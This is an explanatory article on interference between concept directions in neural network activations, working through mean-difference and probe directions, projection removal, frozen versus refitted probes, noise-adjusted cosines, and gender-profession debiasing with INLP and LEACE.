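# Interference between concept directions in neural networks: when removing one concept damages another

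## Concept directions and what it means to remove one

For each input, each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand entries long. This list is called the activation, and it is a vector in a space with one dimension per entry. Much research on how networks work internally rests on the idea that a human concept, such as whether a text describes a woman or is in French, corresponds to a direction in that space.

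Once a concept has a direction, one can remove it by subtracting the part of every activation that lies along that direction. People do this to take gender out of a system that screens job applicants, for instance, or to find out whether a model relies on a concept. Removing one concept can also unintentionally damage another. For example, a classifier that identifies nurses from the same activations may get worse after gender is removed. Interference is this loss in classifying concept B after removing concept A. Removing A may harm B much more than removing B harms A, and this difference is called the asymmetry.

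### Finding a direction

The claim that a concept "is" a direction has at least three meanings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It can mean that the differences between paired words such as "king" and "queen" all point the same way, that a linear classifier can predict the concept from the activation, or that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output (steering). One vector won't necessarily do all three, so it matters how researchers found the direction.

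Two recipes dominate. Take an invented network whose activations have only three numbers, and four short biographies:

| Biography | Activation |
|---|---|
| woman, nurse | (3, 1, 1) |
| woman, nurse | (3, 1, 3) |
| man, not a nurse | (1, 0, −1) |
| man, nurse | (1, 0, 1) |

The mean difference is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. The activations average (3, 1, 2) for the women and (1, 0, 0) for the men, so the gender direction is (2, 1, 2).

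The other method trains a probe, a linear classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. The list of weights is the probe direction. For these four texts, the classifier that leaves the widest gap between women and men (a support vector machine, a common choice) has weights (2, 1, 0). It scores both women 7 and both men 2, so a cut-off of 4.5 separates them. The third entry gets zero weight because it does not help separate the groups. It is higher for women on average, but the value 1 occurs in both groups. The mean difference still includes it, partly because the women in this sample are more often nurses.

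Real probes can also pick up accidental correlations in the data. If French texts were disproportionately about men, Park and colleagues note, a probe for French could pick up maleness as evidence. To guard against this, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had a language model write matched stories. Each pair shares a setup, but one story expresses the concept and the other its opposite. They did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, with 1,000 stories on each side, and took mean differences in six language models. With eight stories a side, the vectors separated unseen stories fairly well, but two vectors for the same concept from independent samples pointed in quite different directions. With the full set, two halves of the data gave almost the same vector. A direction that classifies well may therefore still change with the sample, and its measured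 angle to another concept's direction may change too.

The usual measure of that angle is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The two gender directions above, (2, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), have a cosine of 5 / (3 × 2.236), or about 0.75. They are about 42 degrees apart, although they describe the same concept in the same four texts.

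A weakness of cosine similarity is that it depends on the choice of coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the first coordinate turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Park and colleagues show that transforming a language model's final representations in this way leaves every predicted probability unchanged if the word vectors that multiply them are adjusted to compensate. Training therefore does not determine which coordinates to use, and the ordinary cosine is a convention.

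### Why directions overlap

Removing one concept would leave the rest unchanged if every concept had a direction perpendicular to all the others. But a space of 4,000 dimensions holds at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model would presumably benefit from representing many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that, when each feature of the input was rarely present, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, using directions that were not perpendicular. In this arrangement, called superposition, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

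Researchers dispute how far it explains real networks. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the classic evidence, and that about 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations taken separately) in one large language model have one main function. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this did not significantly change the big picture, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported.

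Concept directions overlap partly for lack of room and partly because concepts occur together in data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to appear together received overlapping directions, and the overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also distinguishes incidental overlap, which comes from crowding, from structural overlap, which reflects relationships in the data.

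Structural overlap is probably the greater worry when removing a concept, because the large cosines are between related concepts. In one layer of the model Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the direction for warmth (against coldness) and the one for empathy (against indifference). The median cosine between warmth and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, which is small but still larger than chance would typically produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

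Much of this literature uses "interference" to mean the overlap between concept directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlap alone is incomplete, because two directions can overlap a great deal without consequence if their concepts are never active together. Their measure multiplies the overlap by how often and how strongly both concepts are active. It still describes how a network's features add up, but detecting interference in the sense of lost accuracy requires removing one concept and testing a classifier for another.

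### Removing a direction

Let u be a concept direction scaled to length 1. Removal replaces each activation x by

x' = x − (u · x) u

The dot product u · x measures how far x extends along u, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For the mean difference (2, 1, 2), which has length 3, u is (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Take the first biography, x = (3, 1, 1). Here u · x = 2 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 3, and so

x' = (3, 1, 1) − 3 × (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0, −1)

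The result has no component along u. It is also the closest such point to the original, which is why Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe this kind of projection as the least harmful way to disable a given linear classifier. In the invented network, the projection removes the concept completely. The first woman's activation is now identical to that of the man who is not a nurse, and the second woman's is identical to that of the male nurse.

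What happens to a probe for some other concept, with weights w? Its score on the new activation is

w · x' = w · x − (u · x)(w · u) = (w − (w · u) u) · x

After u is removed from the activations, an unchanged probe with weights w gives the same output as a probe with weights w − (w · u)u would give on the original activations. If w is perpendicular to u, then w · u = 0 and the removal does not affect the probe. Otherwise, the component of w along u no longer contributes to the probe's output. How much accuracy the probe loses depends on the cosine between w and u and on how the activations are spread.

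Suppose the probe for nurses uses only the third number, w = (0, 0, 1), and classifies a biography as a nurse's when the score is above zero. It is right on all four biographies. After gender is removed, the probe acts like (−4/9, −2/9, 5/9), and its score for the first biography falls from 1 to −1. It now misclassifies one of the three nurses, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Training a new probe cannot fix this, because that nurse and the man who is not a nurse now have identical activations.

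Removing gender lowers the nurse probe's performance by 25 points, but removing the nurse probe's direction, (0, 0, 1), does not affect the gender probe. The gender probe's weights are (2, 1, 0), so it does not use the third number.

The gender removal used a mean difference and the nursing removal used a probe's weights, so the asymmetry between them doesn't show that nursing depends on gender in this network and not the reverse. Removing the mean difference for nursing instead, which is (4/3, 2/3, 8/3), lowers the gender probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%. This reverses the asymmetry, even though the four texts and two probes are the same.

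### Two operations called orthogonalisation

Writers sometimes call removal "orthogonalisation", because it makes the activations orthogonal (perpendicular) to u. The same word also names an operation on the concept directions themselves. The simplest version replaces a second direction v with v − (v · u)u, which is perpendicular to u. This applies the same arithmetic to v instead of to the activations. Because nothing has been removed from the activations, every existing classifier produces the same outputs as before, and there is no interference.

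Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, do this for many directions at once. They start with celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties often appear together, so the two concept directions overlap, and steering an image to add a necktie may also add a moustache. They then refit the directions with a penalty on every pair that is not perpendicular. If the penalty outweighs everything else, the directions will probably end up perpendicular but no longer point at their concepts.

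Scoring untouched activations with the tidied vector v − (v · u)u gives the same numbers as scoring cleaned activations with the original v, because the tidied vector has the same form as the weights a probe effectively has after removal. One can still go back to the original vector after tidying, but removal takes the component out of the activations for every later use.

### Frozen and refitted probes

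After removing a concept, researchers can test a classifier in two ways. They can use a frozen probe, which was trained before the removal and left unchanged, to check whether that particular classifier still works. Or they can use a refitted probe, which is trained again on the new activations, to check whether a linear classifier can still find the information.

The answers can differ completely. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example. Let a network write a value y twice, as the activation (y, y), and let the probe use only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The frozen probe is dead, but a refitted one reads y off the second number without any loss. (Removing the mean difference, which points along (1, 1), would have deleted both copies.)

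Jiang found the same pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. When Jiang removed one probe direction and refitted the probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, one network lost close to a third of its performance because it had depended on the deleted copy of the depth information, but the refitted probe still recovered the depth perfectly.

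Language models show the gap on a larger scale. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems in eleven languages and removed up to ten directions at once that were meant to capture which language a problem was in. At the layers they singled out, the frozen probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models but was still 94.6% in the fourth. The refitted probe's accuracy stayed above 99.7% throughout. Removing the directions along which the activations varied most, chosen without language labels, also greatly reduced the frozen probe's accuracy in the same three models. Removing random directions did not reduce it. A large drop in the frozen probe's accuracy can therefore occur just because the removed directions account for much of the variation in the activations.

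Removing A can break an existing classifier for B without deleting B. This has happened if the frozen probe for B gets worse but the refitted one does not. If the refitted probe also gets worse, some information about B is no longer available to a linear classifier.

Whether the frozen loss or the refitted loss matters depends on why the concept is removed. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to keep sensitive decisions such as hiring and loan approvals from depending on gender or race. Because the projection may harm the network's final layer, they retrained that layer afterwards. In their setting, the frozen loss is therefore temporary, and the refitted loss is the lasting loss from debiasing. Other researchers remove a concept to test whether a model uses it. If performance drops, the cause may be damage to a neighbouring concept, in which case they would attribute the drop to the wrong concept.

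Frozen probes matter most in monitoring. Developers use concept directions both to check a model for signs of, for example, deception and to change its behavior through steering or removal. A probe installed before such a change is a frozen probe. Unless someone refits it, it keeps scoring activations it no longer fits, and it may miss what it was meant to detect even though the activations still contain that information.

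## A worked model of the loss: what cosine similarity predicts and where asymmetry comes from

The invented network had four texts, so accuracy could change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Replacing them with large clouds of activations gives formulas for the loss. These formulas show several reasons why removing A may harm B more than removing B harms A.

### The model

Suppose half the texts in a dataset express concept B, and their activations scatter around one average in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. The activations of the other texts scatter around a second average in a cloud of the same shape. The difference between the two averages is B's mean difference, b. The scatter, or noise, comes from everything else that varies between texts. Its covariance matrix, S, has the variance of each activation entry on the diagonal and shows how each pair of entries varies together in the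 other cells. Concept A has its own balanced dataset, with mean difference a and the same S.

A probe with weights v turns each activation into a score. The average scores of the two classes differ by v · b, and the scores within a class have variance vᵀSv. How well the probe separates the classes depends on the ratio

(v · b) / √(vᵀSv)

The weights w_B = S⁻¹b make this ratio as large as possible. Its largest value is the discriminability d, and d² = bᵀS⁻¹b.

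No curved boundary can do better than a flat one in this model. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a general rule for telling two Gaussian clouds apart, with a quadratic term proportional to the difference between their inverse covariance matrices. That term is zero when the clouds have the same shape. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, under the same assumption and with unlimited data, logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, finds the direction S⁻¹b.

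With the cut-off halfway between the two average scores, each average is d/2 standard deviations from it. The accuracy is therefore

Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. A d of 0 gives 50%, a d of 2 gives 84.1% and a d of 4 gives 97.7%.

### Equal noise in every direction

Start with the simplest case, in which the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. Then d is the distance between the class averages divided by σ. Removing a direction u splits b into a part along u, which disappears, and a part perpendicular to u, which survives. If the cosine between u and b is c, the surviving part has length ‖b‖√(1 − c²). The noise in the surviving directions does not change, so for a refitted probe

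d' = d √(1 − c²)

The table applies this to a strong concept (d = 4) and a weak one (d = 1.5), with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Cosine with the removed direction | Share of d that survives | Accuracy, strong concept | Accuracy, weak concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97.7% | 77.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 97.7% (0.05) | 77.2% (0.1) |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 95.8% (1.9) | 74.2% (3.1) |
| 0.8 | 60.0% | 88.5% (9.2) | 67.4% (10.0) |

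Because the formula squares the cosine, small overlaps barely reduce d. The median cosine between warmth and other concepts in Qwen3-8B is 0.163, so removing warmth would typically lower another concept's d by about 1%. The cosine between warmth and empathy is 0.943, so removing warmth would cut an empathy classifier's d to a third of its value. If the classifier's accuracy started at 97.7%, it would fall to 74.7%. These figures assume equal noise, which Qwen3-8B surely does not have.

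The losses in the table are asymmetric even though the geometry is the same both ways. At a cosine of 0.5, removing either concept reduces the other's d by 13.4%, but the weak concept loses 3.1 points when the strong one is removed, while the strong concept loses only 1.9 points when the weak one is removed. The strong concept loses less because its classes are far apart, so few examples lie near the cut-off.

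Above a cosine of about 0.84, the strong concept loses more accuracy than the weak one because it starts further above chance. If erased completely, it loses 47.7 points, against 27.3 for the weak one. A large loss of d can also leave the accuracy of a near-perfect classifier almost unchanged. At a cosine of 0.8, a concept with d = 8 loses 40% of its d and still has 99.2% accuracy. Converting accuracies to d before comparing two losses avoids these distortions, at least if the clouds are roughly Gaussian.

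### Noise with a shape

In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a few dimensions carry much of the variance in activations, as Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) note in *Concepts Whisper*. The same overlap therefore does more damage in a low-variance direction than in a high-variance one.

On cleaned activations, any probe gives the same scores as a probe on the original activations whose weights are perpendicular to u. Refitting therefore means finding the best weights v for which v · u = 0. To find them, multiply every activation by S^(−1/2). This operation, called whitening, stretches the quiet directions and shrinks the noisy ones until the noise has variance 1 everywhere. The mean difference becomes S^(−1/2)b, the removed direction becomes S^(−1/2)u, and the equal-noise result applies:

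d'² = d² (1 − c²), with c = uᵀS⁻¹b / √(uᵀS⁻¹u × bᵀS⁻¹b)

Here c is still a cosine, but it uses uᵀS⁻¹b in place of the ordinary dot product u · b. The refitted probe loses a fraction c² of d².

This result does not depend on how one removes u. The projection used so far moves each activation along u onto the plane perpendicular to u. An oblique projection also moves it along u, but onto a tilted plane. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that a refitted linear classifier makes the same predictions whichever plane one chooses, provided its training does not penalise large weights.

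If the removed directions are the mean differences a and b, swapping A and B does not change c, so each refitted probe loses the same share of its d², even when the noise is larger in some directions than in others. Any asymmetry in accuracy comes from a difference in strength between the two concepts.

That symmetry disappears if one removes probe directions instead. With u = S⁻¹a, the share B loses is

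c² = (aᵀS⁻²b)² / (aᵀS⁻³a × bᵀS⁻¹b)

Swapping A and B leaves the numerator unchanged but changes the denominator to bᵀS⁻³b × aᵀS⁻¹a. The two denominators are equal when the noise is equal, but not in general.

### An example with two numbers

Let each activation have two entries with uncorrelated noise, of variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The mean differences are a = (4, 2) and b = (0, 3). Because the noise is uncorrelated, S⁻¹ simply divides each product by the variance of its entry. Before any removal,

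d² for A = 4²/4 + 2²/1 = 8, so the accuracy is Φ(1.414) = 92.1%

d² for B = 0²/4 + 3²/1 = 9, so the accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 93.3%

For the removal of mean differences, the formula needs aᵀS⁻¹b = (4 × 0)/4 + (2 × 3)/1 = 6. Then

c² = 6² / (8 × 9) = 0.5

Each concept loses half its d². A's falls from 8 to 4, which gives Φ(1) = 84.1%, and B's falls from 9 to 4.5, which gives Φ(1.061) = 85.6%.

We can check this without the formula, because removing one of the two directions leaves only one. Removing (4, 2) leaves (1, −2). Along that direction, B's average scores differ by 6 and the variance is 1² × 4 + 2² × 1 = 8, so d² = 36/8 = 4.5.

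The ordinary cosine between a and b is 0.45. With this value, the equal-noise formula predicts a loss of 20% of d² and an accuracy of 91.0% for B, which is more than five points too high.

We now remove the probe directions, S⁻¹a = (1, 2) and S⁻¹b = (0, 3). The second has the same direction as (0, 1). The ordinary cosine between the probe directions is 0.89, whichever concept comes first.

- Removing (1, 2) leaves the direction (2, −1). B's average scores along it differ by only 3, and their variance is 2² × 4 + 1² × 1 = 17. B's d² falls from 9 to 9/17, or 0.53, and its accuracy to 64.2%.
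- Removing (0, 1) leaves the first entry. A's averages differ by 4 there, with variance 4, so its d² is 4 and its accuracy is 84.1%, the same as after the removal of B's mean difference.

All the accuracies below are for refitted probes.

| Removed direction | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| A's mean difference, (4, 2) | 50% | 85.6% |
| B's mean difference, (0, 3) | 84.1% | 50% |
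| A's probe direction, (1, 2) | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| B's probe direction, (0, 1) | 84.1% | 50% |

Removing A's probe direction lowers B by 29 points, while removing B's lowers A by 8, although the cosine is 0.89 in both cases. A's mean difference lies mostly along the first entry, which is noisy, so its probe gives more weight to the second entry. B depends entirely on the second entry, so removing A's probe direction takes away most of B's signal. B's mean difference lies along an axis of the noise, so its probe direction is the same as its mean difference.

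Removing A's probe direction also harms B more than it harms A. A refitted probe for A still gets 76.7%, because the two class averages for A still differ along (2, −1). This is why Ravfogel and colleagues' method trains a probe, removes its direction and repeats until no probe works. Removing the mean difference takes only one step, because the class averages then coincide and no linear classifier can beat chance on the data used to compute them. Researchers call this condition linear guardedness and a removal that achieves it linear erasure.

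The probe's tilt away from the mean difference is a general effect. Marks and Tegmark describe it for true and false statements. If another feature varies in the data and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression turns the probe to avoid that feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) likewise distinguishes the direction in which a feature moves activations from the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The two can differ when other features are correlated with that feature or not perpendicular to it.

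To test which of the two directions a language model uses, Marks and Tegmark steered Llama 2 models as they judged statements about the meaning of Spanish words. A score of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Mean differences scored highest in seven of the eight conditions that compared them with logistic regression and a third method, although all three kinds of probe classified the statements about equally well. This suggests that mean differences are the better choice for removing what the model uses, though the evidence covers only one concept in one family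 of models.

### Frozen probes

A frozen probe cannot adjust its weights. Suppose its cut-off is zero and the two class averages for B lie on opposite sides of the origin, equally far away. (Otherwise removal also shifts all the scores relative to the cut-off, which can do further damage.) Before the removal, the average scores differ by w_B · b. Removing A's direction, scaled to length 1 and written u_A, reduces this signal by

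(w_B · u_A)(u_A · b)

The first factor measures how heavily B's probe weights the removed direction, and the second measures how much of B's mean difference lies along it. If either is zero, B loses no signal. Swapping the concepts gives (w_A · u_B)(u_B · a), which contains a different probe and a different mean difference. The two products need not be equal, even when each is divided by its original signal.

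In the two-number example, removing the mean differences reduces the signal of B's frozen probe by 20%, from 9 to 7.2, and that of A's by 50%, from 8 to 4. Yet both probes lose exactly half their d², because the noise in their scores also changes. Its standard deviation rises from 3 to 3.39 for B and falls from 2.83 to 2 for A. Because only one direction remains, these frozen probes do as well as refitted ones.

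A three-dimensional example is enough to separate the two. Let the noise variances be 100, 1 and 1, and the mean differences be a = (3, 3, 0) and b = (0, 3, 3). Then c² is 0.495 whichever concept is removed.

| Concept tested, after removing the other's mean difference | Before | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| B | 98.3% | 93.4% | 67.0% |

B's probe has weights (0, 3, 3), so the very noisy first number doesn't affect its scores. Removing A's direction has the same effect as changing those weights to (−1.5, 1.5, 3), which lets that noise in. The probe's signal falls by only a quarter, but the standard deviation of its scores rises from 4.2 to 15.4. Refitting the probe nearly repairs this, because the new weights can rely mostly on the third number. When B's direction is removed instead, A's frozen probe loses half its signal but picks up no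 new noise, so refitting doesn't help.

When the probes are refitted, A loses more than B, 7.6 points to 4.9. When they are frozen, B loses more than A, 31.3 points to 7.6. This reversal could not happen if the noise were equal in every direction, because the best probe would then point along the mean difference, and its cleaned version would still be the best one available. Holstege and colleagues similarly note that the choice of oblique projection for the removal typically changes a frozen probe's predictions but makes no difference to a probe refitted without a penalty on its weights.

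### Both concepts in one dataset

So far each concept has had its own data, with the same noise covariance S. In practice researchers often use one set of texts labelled for both concepts. Differences in A then add to the noise within each class of B. If the labels are balanced and independent, the within-class covariance for B becomes S + aaᵀ/4. The class distributions are no longer exactly Gaussian, so Φ(d/2) is only approximate, but d² still measures how well a linear probe can separate the classes.

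In the two-number example, this extra noise lowers B's starting d² from 9 to 6. Removing A's mean difference also removes the extra noise, so B still ends at 4.5 and loses 25% of its d² instead of 50%. A falls from 5.23 to 4, a loss of 23.5%, so a small asymmetry appears even in d² with mean differences removed and probes refitted.

Removing A damages B less when A is stronger. If c², measured with S alone, is 0.5, B loses 44% of its d² when A has d = 1 and 9% when A has d = 6. Using A's direction would add a lot of noise to B's scores when A is strong, so B's probe makes little use of it even before removal. This may be one reason why removing a prominent concept sometimes does little harm.

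Correlated labels also cause overlap. If women in the data are more often nurses, for example, the mean difference for gender contains part of the mean difference for occupation, and vice versa.

### Concepts with many values

A concept such as profession needs more than one direction. The differences between the average representations of 28 professions span up to 27 dimensions, which together form the concept subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, give the difference in dimension between concepts as one reason why interference is not symmetric. They argue that a single gender direction is unlikely to overlap much with the directions that encode another concept, especially if the network stores the same information in several places.

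In the extreme case, the mean difference for gender lies entirely inside the 27-dimensional profession subspace. Removing that subspace then removes the whole difference, and a gender probe falls to 50% whatever the shape of the noise. Removing gender removes only one of the 27 dimensions that profession uses.

If the 28 profession averages are all equally far apart and the noise is equal in every direction, removing any one direction in the subspace reduces d² by an average of 1/27, or 3.7%, across the 378 pairs of professions. For a pair with d = 4, this loss would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 97.5%.

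The average loss can hide a larger loss for one pair of professions. Suppose the removed direction runs exactly from the average for nurses to the average for surgeons. Removing it makes the two averages coincide, so no classifier can tell the two professions apart. Each of the 52 pairs that include exactly one of them loses a quarter of its d² (97.7% falls to 95.8% if d = 4), and the other 325 pairs lose nothing. Overall accuracy on 28 professions might barely move, so a low figure for interference does not rule out a large loss for particular professions.

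The same reasoning works for partial overlap. We choose perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and define T as the sum of the squared cosines between every vector for A and every vector for B. T is the same whichever concept is removed. Removing A removes an average share T/k_B of the squared length of B's directions, where k_B is the number of dimensions in B's subspace, and removing B removes T/k_A of A's. The concept with fewer dimensions therefore loses the larger share. For gender inside profession, T is 1, so removing profession removes 100% of gender's squared length, while removing gender removes an average of 3.7% of profession's.

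Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive this identity in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* for two subspaces with the same number of dimensions, where the two shares are always equal. They caution that the effect on meaning needs separate evaluation. The identity uses the ordinary dot product and counts every direction equally, so it measures how much length is lost. Depending on the noise, the same lost length may cause a larger or smaller loss of accuracy.

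Removing many dimensions does little damage by itself. A random 27-dimensional subspace of a 4,000-dimensional space contains on average only 0.7% of the squared length of any given direction. The asymmetry becomes large when the subspace for one concept contains the direction for the other.

### Which inner product should a cosine use?

In the two-number example, the ordinary cosine between the same two concepts was 0.45 using the mean differences and 0.89 using the probe directions. Computing a cosine requires choosing an inner product, and people who report cosines often don't mention their choice.

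The cosine that predicts the loss uses an inner product determined by the noise covariance S. For the mean differences a and b, the inner product uses S⁻¹, and the cosine is √0.5, or about 0.71. For probe weights, it uses S, which gives the same cosine because w_AᵀSw_B equals aᵀS⁻¹b. This cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores among examples of the same class, so with well-fitted probes one can estimate it from their outputs without inverting a large matrix.

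Park and colleagues, who showed that training does not determine the ordinary cosine, proposed a different inner product for a different purpose. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely of the other, and they wanted such concepts to be perpendicular. The choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but it is not separable from the choice between English and Russian. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes all separable concepts perpendicular.

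To find one, they assume that the value of one concept in a randomly chosen word from the vocabulary gives no information about the value of a separable concept. Let γ stand for the vector that the model assigns to each word it can output. For two concept directions g and h built from differences between such word vectors, they use

⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ h

The assumption narrows the choice but leaves one free number per dimension. The paper sets all of these to 1 and acknowledges that this has no principled basis. In Llama 2, most pairs among 27 concepts came out nearly perpendicular. Some exceptions made sense. For example, capitalisation overlapped with several contrasts between languages, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

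The formula looks like the one for the loss, but it uses a different covariance and different vectors. Cov(γ) describes how word vectors vary across the vocabulary, while S describes how activations vary within a class. The word-vector differences g and h act like probe weights on the final activations. For directions in the activation space itself, the corresponding inner product uses Cov(γ) without the inverse. Two concepts can therefore be perpendicular under the causal inner product, and removing one can still damage the other. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work.

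Researchers still use cosine similarity to measure separability. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of multilingual models, treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique aimed partly at Park and colleagues' work, found that almost everything is nearly perpendicular after whitening. This included joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, categories filled with random objects, and even the word vectors of an untrained model. This is partly because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence of separability unless it is clearly closer to zero than the values for made-up concepts.

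Acharya and colleagues tested whether the particular directions in the word-vector covariance matter by mapping concept directions from one language to another in 17 models, with and without whitening. Whitening improved the result in 50.3% of comparisons, and a control that assigned the same variances to random directions improved it in 51.0%, so they found no sign that the real directions help on this task. In 13 of the 17 models, however, the mean differences of concepts lay further towards the low-variance directions of that covariance than random vectors did. The inverse covariance magnifies those directions, so whitening probably changes the cosines between concepts more than those between random vectors.

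Some evidence also supports the ordinary cosine as a measure of meaning. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the positions of words along concept directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings, and whitening weakened the agreement. The cosines between the directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the same scales were correlated in a survey of people. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes the ordinary geometry as capturing some meaning. The ordinary cosine may therefore better predict whether people would find two concepts related, while the noise-adjusted cosine may better predict how much a refitted probe loses.

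*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a single fixed inner product. It treats two final activations as close if they lead the model to similar predictions, so distances depend on where in the space they are measured. In this geometry, activations and probe weights belong to different spaces, and adding a probe's weights to an activation, as some steering methods do, is a "type mismatch". Projecting out a probe direction seems to involve the same mismatch, since it treats a list of weights as a displacement of the activation. Treating the weights this way reduced B to 64.2% in the two-number example.

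S can change with the layer and the dataset, so a cosine adjusted for one set of texts may not predict the loss on another. With 4,000 dimensions and fewer than 4,000 examples, the estimated covariance matrix also has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, but the cosine then depends partly on that constant, especially in low-variance directions, where S⁻¹ has the most effect.

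## Gender and profession in biographies: a loss that runs one way

The clearest measured asymmetry comes from short biographies. Removing gender from a language model's activations barely affects a classifier for profession, but removing profession makes gender much harder to classify. The asymmetry appears only with some methods of finding the directions to remove.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the dataset for *Bias in Bios* (2019) by searching Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The profession label comes from the first sentence, which is removed from the text given to classifiers. The gender label comes from the pronouns, so it has only two values. One of their classifiers correctly classified 71% of the male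 surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Gaps like this led other researchers to try removing gender from the activations.

### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a linear probe to predict gender and removes the probe's direction. Each round takes out one more dimension, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The process ends when no new linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

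For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues refined their method by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. They did this because a classifier may fail to detect gender in the dataset as a whole but still detect it among nurses, for example. This should also stop the classifier from using profession as a clue to gender, since everyone in its training data has the same profession.

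They applied the method to BERT, a language model that represents each biography as a vector of 768 numbers. After 300 rounds, the accuracy of a refitted profession classifier fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They concluded from their experiments that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions encode gender.

That number may reflect the method more than gender. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the mean difference makes the classes linearly inseparable and disturbs the rest of the space less. This works because removing the mean difference makes the class averages coincide, as in the worked model.

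Repeated removal can also damage other concepts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that when gender and profession are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender can give weight to profession features even if the gender features alone separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the profession features also separate the few examples closest to the boundary, because using them widens the gap between the classes. Removing the probe's direction mixes the two sets of features, and later rounds of removal cannot undo the damage. In their experiments, the damage grew with the correlation until the classifier for the main task was no more accurate than random guessing.

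### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues replaced the loop with one calculation in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. It has three steps.

1. Subtract the average activation and whiten the result, so that the activations vary equally in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance between each whitened coordinate and the labels, and project out the directions that these covariances span. Gender gives one direction, and 28 professions give at most 27.
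3. Undo the whitening and add the average back.

For a concept with two values, the three steps reduce to

x' = x − a × (w · (x − m)) / (w · a)

where m is the average activation, a is the mean difference and w is the best probe's weights, S⁻¹a. Each activation moves along the mean difference, and the probe's score determines how far.

In the two-number example from the worked model, a = (4, 2) and w = (1, 2). Suppose the average activation is zero and take the point x = (3, 0). Its score is w · x = 3, and w · a = 8, so LEACE subtracts three eighths of (4, 2) and leaves (1.5, −0.75). The ordinary projection moves the point farther along the same line, to (0.6, −1.2). The average squared distance moved over the whole dataset is 7.5 for LEACE and 8.4 for the ordinary projection. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear map that removes the concept changes the activations less on average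 than LEACE does.

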